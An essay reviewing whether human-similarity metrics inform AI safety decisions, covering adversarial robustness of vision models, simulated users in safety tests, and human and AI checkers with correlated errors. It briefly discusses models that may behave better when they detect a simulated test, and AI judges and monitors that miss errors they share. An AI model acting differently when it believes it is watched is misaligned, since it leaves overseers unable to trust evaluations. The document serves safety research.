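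Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested 118 models from Brain-Score's collection against deliberate attacks. A model's average neural score explained at most 13% of the variance in accuracy under attack. The average behavioural score explained 7% under the weakest attack and had no significant relation to accuracy under the two stronger ones. Many individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness. The best predictors of robustness were benchmarks involving texture, including several that test whether a model classifies by shape rather than texture.

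Even the strongest of these attacks had only a quarter of the usual RobustBench budget, so the study provides little evidence about stronger ones. Hoak and colleagues also had to drop seven models whose first layer imitates V1, because the attack software couldn't run on them. They suspect that earlier reports overestimated the robustness of such models. A high average similarity score is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will resist attack, and attacking it directly is a much better test.

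### Does robustness bring similarity?

The evidence in the other direction looked stronger at first. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used networks to design changes to photographs, then showed people the altered photographs for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. Changes designed with an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers, but with an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the researchers designed changes to make people see a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

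These changes were small compared with the difference between two photographs, but they were not faint. The largest allowed change, if spread evenly, would shift each colour value by about 8% of its range, roughly five times the RobustBench limit. The changes had to be about twice as strong to disrupt people as often as they disrupted a similar robust network.

Brain recordings also give some support. In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. Both predicted how a monkey's IT neurons would respond almost equally well. But when they used each network to design images that should raise or lower the neurons' firing by set amounts, only the robust network's images did so precisely. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and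 Control* adds that some models that can't be used to design effective images can still predict which of another model's images will work.

In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) found a similar split among models fitted to human fMRI data. Changes too small for people to see could push an ordinary model's predicted response far outside the expected range, while robust models were much more stable. The study didn't measure how the brain responds to these changes, so the comparison depends on the assumption that it hardly responds. Qian and colleagues, however, used decision variable correlation and found that robust networks were no closer to monkeys than ordinary ones.

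If changes designed on a network also work on people, the two must share some sensitivities, but they may still ignore different things. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested this by adjusting random noise until it produced nearly the same activity in a network as a photograph did. The paper calls the result a model metamer. The network classifies the metamer and the photograph the same way, so people should recognise the metamer too if they ignore the same differences between images. When metamers were matched to the late stages of ordinary networks, people mostly couldn't recognise them. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but they were still harder to recognise than natural images.

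Across 26 vision models, robustness correlated at 0.73 with how well people recognised the metamers, mainly because adversarially trained models did better than the rest on both. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not significant.

### Images that divide two models

Most accurate classifiers give the same answers to ordinary photographs, so those photographs can't show which classifier is more like people. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, proposed constructing images on which two models confidently disagree. In its simplest form, the score they maximise is

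c(x) = min{p_A(a | x), p_B(b | x)}

where p_A(a | x) is the probability that model A gives to category a for image x, and p_B(b | x) is the probability that model B gives to category b. The score is high only if both models are confident. Whatever people say about the image, they can't agree with both models, so at least one model must be wrong about them. An ordinary adversarial attack, by contrast, has to assume that the alteration leaves people's answer unchanged.

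Golan and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits and small photographs. No model predicted people's judgements as well as other people did. The best models learned what images of each category look like as well as how to label them, but some networks trained only to label images did better on the ordinary test images. For pairs of such networks, the search often produced images in which people saw no object. A network that confidently labels such an image is clearly not responding as a person would, but its answer reveals little about where it separates lions from dogs.

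### A test of robust ImageNet classifiers

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by searching among the outputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. Their images all contain object-like forms, though some are hard to name. They tested four adversarially trained classifiers: two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L).

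The images came from eight categories, including lion, golden retriever, race car and container ship. For each of the six pairs of classifiers, the researchers assigned the two classifiers different categories in all 56 possible ways and kept the three most controversial images each time, for a total of 1,008. Sixty people judged 168 images each, so every image received ten judgements. They chose between the two categories the classifiers favoured and said how confident they were.

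| Predictor of one person's choices | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers | built to set it against another | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the other people | the same images | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four classifiers | built from the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers | all | 67.3% on average |
| One other person | all | 81.3% on average |

Ambiguous images don't explain the chance-level scores. On images that all ten people classified the same way, the four classifiers still agreed with them only 45% to 55% of the time. When people said they were certain, agreement was 48% to 53%. On a score that also took confidence into account, the two convolutional networks corresponded weakly with people, but the transformers showed no significant correspondence.

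### Why the chance-level score is a severe test

The four classifiers score low partly because of how Reznik and colleagues chose the images. Suppose two classifiers choose between two answers for each photograph, each matches people on 95% of photographs, and half of each one's errors are shared. They disagree on 5% of the photographs, and each matches people on half of those. Both would therefore score only 50% on a test made up of just the disputed photographs.

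In each trial, two of the four classifiers gave different answers and people had to choose between them, so every choice matched exactly one classifier. The average score over the four therefore had to be 50%, but a single classifier could have scored far higher if the others scored lower. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's probabilities, that classifier scored 85% to 88%. In the real data, none of the four stood out. This is good evidence that none of them draws category boundaries where people do, but it doesn't mean that robust classifiers usually predict people's choices no better than chance.

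The 17 other classifiers give a fairer estimate of typical agreement with people on these images, because the researchers didn't use them to make or select the images. Their average agreement with people was 67.3%, about 55% of the way from chance to the agreement between two people. Their average agreement with one another was no higher, at 67.2%, so they don't seem to share one alternative way of sorting the images.

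Even this estimate applies only to images chosen because two robust classifiers disagreed about them. Agreement on ordinary photographs would probably be much higher. The experiment also covers only eight categories, one image generator and one type of attack budget.

### Human-like on photographs, but not elsewhere

A classifier can label photographs as people do while relying on cues that people don't use. Golan and colleagues give the example of a network that tells pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, since owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. The network would do well on any similar collection of photographs, and only images from outside such collections would reveal the difference.

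Adversarial training doesn't remove this problem, because it only teaches the network to give the same answer for images within a small distance of each training photograph. It doesn't control the answer for images further away, such as a form halfway between a lion and a race car. People may still classify such an image consistently, but the training doesn't push the network to put the boundary between categories where people do.

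The uncontrolled region may be very large. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started with random noise and adjusted it until a network confidently assigned it to a category. They measured the effective dimensionality of the resulting images (how many directions they vary in). For an ordinary ResNet-50 it was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs of one category. The network therefore assigns to the category a huge range of images that no person would put there.

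The gap is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. The comparison set contains only photographs, but people would also recognise a lion in a sketch or under noise. Random noise already varies in every direction, so the high figure partly reflects how little the noise had to change before the network classified it as the target.

Salvatore and colleagues found that the more robust of 18 networks accepted a narrower range of images, though even the most robust accepted far too many. The accepted images started to make sense to people only in the few categories with the narrowest range. This fits the metamer results, in which adversarially trained networks were closer to people than ordinary ones. But among networks that are already robust, the more robust ones have not reliably been closer to people. In Reznik and colleagues' 17 classifiers, accuracy under attack did not correlate significantly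 with human agreement, though a moderate correlation could go undetected with so few classifiers.

Adversarial training is therefore a reason to expect a classifier to have some human-like sensitivities, but a higher RobustBench ranking doesn't suggest that its categories are more human-like. To test whether they are, researchers need people's judgements of images changed by more than the attack budget allows, including images designed to expose that particular classifier's weaknesses.

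## Which metric properties matter for safety decisions

A similarity score might seem to answer several safety questions, including how well a classifier resists attack, whether a language model can play the user in a safety test, whether an attention model will pick out hazards on the road, how easily a system will learn human values, and which model should work beside a human checker. Each question calls for a metric with different properties. In the last case, high similarity can even count against a model.

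### Simulated users in safety tests

Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, holds long conversations with the language model under test, playing the user and simulating the tools. A separate model then scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. The scores measure how the tested model behaves, regardless of whether it resembles people.

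Similarity to humans matters indirectly in safety tests that use simulated users, because a model that can tell its user is simulated may behave better than it would with a real one. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make its scenarios more realistic for this reason. The simulated user has to convince the tested model, and a person's opinion that the conversation sounds natural is only indirect evidence that it does.

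Simulation is hardest to avoid when a test could hurt someone. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) used 516 psychotherapy case reports to simulate patients, each with a network of causes (anxiety leads to avoidance, which leads to isolation). Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients and rated SimAI more authentic on average than rival simulators. The researchers also used SimAI to find safety failures in long conversations between AI systems and vulnerable users.

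A failure found this way deserves attention even if the simulated patient is unrealistic, because the AI system did respond badly to what it was told. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence that the system is safe, since real patients may say things the simulator never generates. The clinicians' ratings don't settle this, because a simulated patient can sound authentic without reacting as a real one would.

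Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how much an AI agent's success rate changes when simulated users replace people. They used τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles flight bookings and shop orders while a language model plays the customer. With the same agent throughout, they compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. A company that required 70% before release could therefore approve the agent based on simulated tests, even though it would fall short with people.

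The simulators made the agent's job easier because they tended to give all the details at the start and seldom complained when it made a mistake. GPT-4o was also polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants from four countries, found that the agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on the simulator. Tests with simulated users overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones.

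### Missed hazards and false alarms

A driving system could use an attention model to decide which parts of a scene to check first, or to predict what the driver will overlook. Suppose a test covers 1,000 locations in road scenes, and 10 of them contain a hazard. Predictor A misses 1 hazard and raises 80 false alarms, while predictor B misses 4 and raises 10. If a miss costs as much as c false alarms, the total costs are

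A: c + 80

B: 4c + 10

These are equal when 3c = 70. So B is better if a miss is less than about 23 times as bad as a false alarm, and A is better if it is worse than that.

Two common metrics lead to opposite conclusions because they weight errors differently. Accuracy counts every error equally. Balanced accuracy averages the share of hazards found and the share of harmless locations not flagged, so here one miss lowers it as much as 99 false alarms.

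| Metric | A | B | Cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.9% | 98.6% | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | 91.0% | 79.5% | 99 |

Neither penalty reflects a judgement about how bad it is to miss a pedestrian. A predictor that never raises an alarm would have the highest accuracy, at 99.0%. Kullback–Leibler divergence and information gain penalize misses heavily, but the size of that penalty isn't based on the harm a miss would cause either.

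If the model gives a probability p of a hazard, the cost can stay out of the model altogether. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of 1 − p, and staying silent has an expected cost of pc, so the system should raise an alarm when

p > 1 / (1 + c)

At c = 23 the threshold is about 4%, and at c = 99 it is 1%. The same model can then serve several uses where mistakes have different consequences, much as one saliency model can produce a different map for each metric.

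The harm from each false alarm can also depend on how many there are. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* that good alerts can significantly improve hazard detection, but poorly designed ones lead to complacency or alert fatigue. In the example, 80 of A's 89 alarms are false. If drivers act on all of B's alarms but only 60% of A's, they will respond to 6 hazards with B and an average of 5.4 with A. B would then be better on both missed hazards and false alarms. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* describes evidence that the balance between these two errors should depend on the strengths and weaknesses of the person receiving the advice.

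Hazards may also be rarer on the road than in the test. If they occur at one location in 1,000 instead of one in 100, and each predictor's error rates stay the same, A is better only if one miss does more harm than about 235 false alarms.

Similarity to people is the right target for only some uses of an attention model. A car that warns drivers about cyclists they haven't noticed needs to predict human attention, including its gaps. But if radiologists tend to neglect one corner of a scan, a model that predicts their gaze perfectly will give that corner a low value, and using the model to decide where to search for tumours would repeat their mistake.

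### Learning human values

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) argue in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* that a system will learn someone's values faster, and do less harm while learning, if it groups actions the way people do. For example, if a person objects when an assistant steals candy, the assistant should predict that they will object to similar actions.

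In the simplest version of their model, the system knows a person's scores y₁ and y₂ for two actions and predicts the score of a third:

ŷ = s_new (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + s_known)

Here s_new is the new action's similarity to each known action, and s_known is the similarity between the two known actions. Suppose the known scores are −2 and −3, and people's similarities are 0.6 for s_new and 0.5 for s_known. The prediction is −2.0. A system that puts s_new at 0.2 predicts −0.67 and treats the new action as far less harmful. A system that instead gets s_known wrong by the same amount, putting it at 0.1, predicts −2.7, which is a smaller error. Errors about new actions mattered more in both this model and the human data below, but an overall similarity score doesn't show which kind of pair a system gets wrong.

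Wynn and colleagues first tested the idea in simulations. A learner repeatedly chose among ten actions and received feedback on each choice. For three learning methods, the correlation between representational alignment and the number of immoral choices ranged from −0.70 to −0.80. Below a certain level of alignment, the learner did worse than a baseline that learned about each action separately. But the setup nearly guaranteed this relationship, because the researchers computed the "human" similarities from the same morality scores that the learner had to discover.

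The next experiment used real judgements of 50 actions. Systems with more human-like similarities generally learned better on ten values, including morality, fairness and honesty. The advantage did not extend to new actions when the system had to learn how difficult people found each action. Human similarities were also not the best choice in a control test, where the system learned the length of each description. The same representation, with the same similarity to people, can therefore be useful for one task and unhelpful for another.

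The effect was much weaker when language models chose the actions themselves. Across nine models, representational alignment correlated at only 0.10 with reward and −0.16 with immoral choices, accounting for 1% and 3% of the variance. Most of these models averaged less than one immoral choice per run, so there was little variation to explain. For a developer choosing between chat models, counting the immoral choices is easier and more informative than measuring similarity. Wynn and colleagues warn against using their dataset as a benchmark of whether models are safe or moral.

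A related hope is that human concepts will be easier to find inside a model whose representations resemble ours. Someone monitoring a model for deception, for example, might look for a direction in its activity that tracks it. An overall similarity score is poor evidence that such a direction exists. In the earlier example with dogs and cars, a model had a centred kernel alignment of 0.994 with a monkey's brain but no information about which way the objects faced. Deception could be an equally small part of a model's activity. A more direct test would be to train a decoder on examples of deception and then try it on new kinds.

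### Choosing a checker with different errors

A checker will miss the mistakes it shares with the system it checks. Suppose a system gets 350 of 1,000 answers wrong, and a checker judging the same questions is equally accurate. If their errors are independent, the checker will be right on about 228 of the system's 350 errors. If the errors correlate at 0.41, it will be right on about 134, and at 0.60, on about 91.

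*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on 3,957 safety-related questions, such as whether an agent's plan is dangerous. The errors of people and models correlated at 0.41, and those of two models, Sonnet and Gemini, at 0.60. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%, but choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. People and a model with similar accuracy can therefore still correct many of each other's errors.

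Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, found a similar pattern with ImageNet16H, the noisy photographs that Hou later used to test models trained on human choices. They estimated the correlation between two observers' underlying confidence in each answer. It was about 0.4 between a person and a network, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. In their model, the strength of the combined signal from two observers is

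r = (1/σ) √[(a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²)]

where a and b are the strengths of each observer's signal, σ is the noise and ρ is the correlation. For two equally good observers, r is 20% higher than for one alone at ρ = 0.4, but only 8% higher at ρ = 0.7. A person may therefore gain more from a network than from a second person, even if the network is somewhat less accurate. Steyvers and colleagues point out that good AI advice should be as independent of human judgement as possible, which is the opposite of what researchers want from a model of the mind.

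However, less similarity is not always better. If one observer's signal is half as strong as the other's, adding the weaker observer leaves r unchanged when ρ = 0.5 but raises it by 12% when ρ is either 0 or 0.8. At 0.8, a statistical method can use the weaker observer's errors to estimate and subtract much of the stronger one's noise. A human checker probably couldn't do this, in which case the usual advice to prefer independent errors still holds.

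The same problem arises when language models check each other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended error consistency to distinguish between different wrong answers and account for each model's probabilities. Their measure keeps the formula for κ, but the observed agreement is now the chance that two models give the same answer if each draws from its own probabilities. The agreement expected by chance is calculated from each model's average probability of being right.

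Nine models then judged other models' answers without an answer key. The marks a model received correlated with its similarity to the judge, at 0.84 on average. After correction for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). Presumably, a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one.

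Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even in comparisons limited to models from different developers. If this continues, adding a second model as a checker will help less as models improve. The evidence is correlational and covers only multiple-choice questions answered by models available by early 2025.

To benefit from a checker whose errors differ from the system's, someone has to decide which of the two to believe when they disagree. In the example with 1,000 answers, the checker that is right about 134 of the system's errors also rejects 134 correct answers. Shi and colleagues tried to automate this choice in 260 ways, using measures such as each source's confidence. Even with the best rule for each, the average result was 0.3 percentage points worse than relying on whichever source was more accurate.

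Helping a human checker can also make them less useful by making their errors more like the model's. When people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, their overall accuracy barely changed, but on questions that Sonnet got wrong it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The study compared conditions but did not establish that the help caused the fall. Prompting models to disagree does not reliably solve the problem. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), human and model forecasting errors were positively correlated, and only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative.

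Some similarity may also be useful, because people may ignore an adviser who keeps contradicting them. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) assume that people follow their own judgement when confident and, when unsure, follow the AI with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them in confident cases.

Suppose a person is right in 60% of the cases they are unsure about, and follows an AI's advice in those cases as often as the AI agrees with them in confident ones. One AI is right in 80% of unsure cases and agrees with the person in 90% of confident ones, so the pair is right in 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78% of unsure cases. Another AI is right in 90% of unsure cases but agrees with the person in only 50% of confident ones, so the pair is right in 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75% of unsure cases, a worse result even though the second AI is more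 accurate.

Amin and colleagues propose using one model that agrees with people when they are confident and another that corrects them when they are unsure. The combination improved accuracy in tests that modelled how people respond to advice. As a safety check it has a gap, because neither model corrects the mistakes that people are confident about.

### Properties that would change a decision

Giving errors weights that match their costs decided between predictors A and B. Seven other properties could change a safety decision too.

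A score should have a stated baseline and a human ceiling before anyone uses it to replace people. Zhou and colleagues rated simulated customers on an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when compared with other people. Most of the index compares a behaviour's rate in the simulator (M) with its rate in people (H), using the formula 2 min(M, H) / (M + H). A simulator that does everything half as often as people would score 67 on these parts, which makes 76 a much weaker reason to drop human testing than it seems.

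A score used for safety decisions must not hide a critical failure in an average. In Shi's study, people's overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5% with one kind of AI help. But their accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 84.9%, so about one and a half times as many of these plans got through. An organisation most concerned about unsafe plans would reject this help, unless it looked only at overall accuracy.

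Averaging can also hide a model that suits a particular use. Of the 16 simulators in the main results of Zhou's study, a different one leads on each of the index's six parts, and the overall winner, DeepSeek-V3.1, leads on none. GPT-4o reproduced the agent's success rates with an error of 0.096, close to the 0.081 between groups of people, but its conversational style scored only 31.5, against 87.4 for people. GPT-4o might therefore be a reasonable choice for estimating how often an agent succeeds but a bad one for testing how the agent handles blunt customers.

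Uncertainty intervals need to be narrower than the difference that would decide between the predictors. Predictor A found three more hazards than B, but only ten of the thousand locations had hazards, and only those count when comparing misses. Even if A found every hazard that B did, a 3–0 split in either direction would happen by chance 25% of the time. With 20 hazards and the same proportions, the split would be 6–0, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

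A metric used for a safety decision must detect the differences that the decision depends on. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) notes that a leading measure of simulated users scores how they communicate rather than what they decide, and that the simulated user in τ-bench cannot decline the goal. A measure of communication alone gives the same score to a simulator that follows dangerous advice and one that refuses it, if they talk the same way. A company testing whether its chatbot could persuade people to stop taking their medication needs a metric that distinguishes these two simulators.

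If a decision depends on why people respond as they do, the metric also has to identify the right model. Suppose a developer wants to predict how anxious users would react to an unreleased feature. Researchers could run a model recovery test on simulated conversations generated from a known causal network. If the metric fails, the developer has little reason to trust the highest-scoring explanation when the situation changes.

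Tests beyond ordinary inputs matter whenever a system will be used by people or in situations missing from the original data. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users represented speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least well, so a good match with other American customers is weak support for a release in India. Researchers can also search for conversations in which two simulators would react differently, as with controversial stimuli, and test how people respond to them.

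Finally, a score has to remain reliable when optimised, since developers will try to raise it. Cloos and colleagues produced high similarity scores from optimised noise. Ordinary tuning can also improve some measures while worsening others. When Zhou's group rewrote a simulator's prompt to make it behave more like the people in their study, some features moved closer to people's. But the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the error in the agent's success rates rose from 0.18 to 0.29, so a developer who checked only the targeted features would have kept the new prompt.

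SimAI's training carries a similar risk because it rewards conversations from which another model can work out the patient's network of causes. A simulated patient could earn more reward by explaining its anxiety more clearly than a real patient would. The researchers told the simulator not to state the network outright and kept it close to its earlier behaviour. Even so, the reward can't serve as evidence of realism after training, so separate evidence is needed, such as real patients' conversations.

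### The case for testing safety directly

Similarity to humans is arguably the wrong target for most of these decisions. People overlook hazards, hold prejudices and believe false claims, so a safe system should often behave differently from them. Testing safety directly also avoids having to infer it from similarity, which is uncertain. We learn more about a classifier's robustness by attacking it than by looking at its Brain-Score, and more about a language model's moral behaviour by counting its immoral choices than by comparing its similarity judgements with people's.

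I would accept this objection wherever a direct test is possible, but some safety properties depend on how people respond. Whether a warning prevents a crash depends on the driver, and whether bad medical advice does harm depends on the patient. Testing these properties directly requires real people or a stand-in that resembles them in the relevant response. By contrast, comparing a checker's errors with the system's on real safety tasks already tests directly how much the checker will catch.

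Direct tests also cover only the situations someone thought to try. The weak correlations that Wynn and colleagues found for language models give little support for assuming that a system with human-like representations will behave acceptably in the others. A similarity score is more useful for finding cases to test, such as two actions that a model groups together but people consider very different.

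Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers use simulated users to compare many agents, then have people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard cases. If the ranking of the agents or the main conclusion changes, developers should rely on the results with people. For safety tests, I would also have people repeat the tasks where a failure would do the most harm, even if no problem appeared with the simulators.
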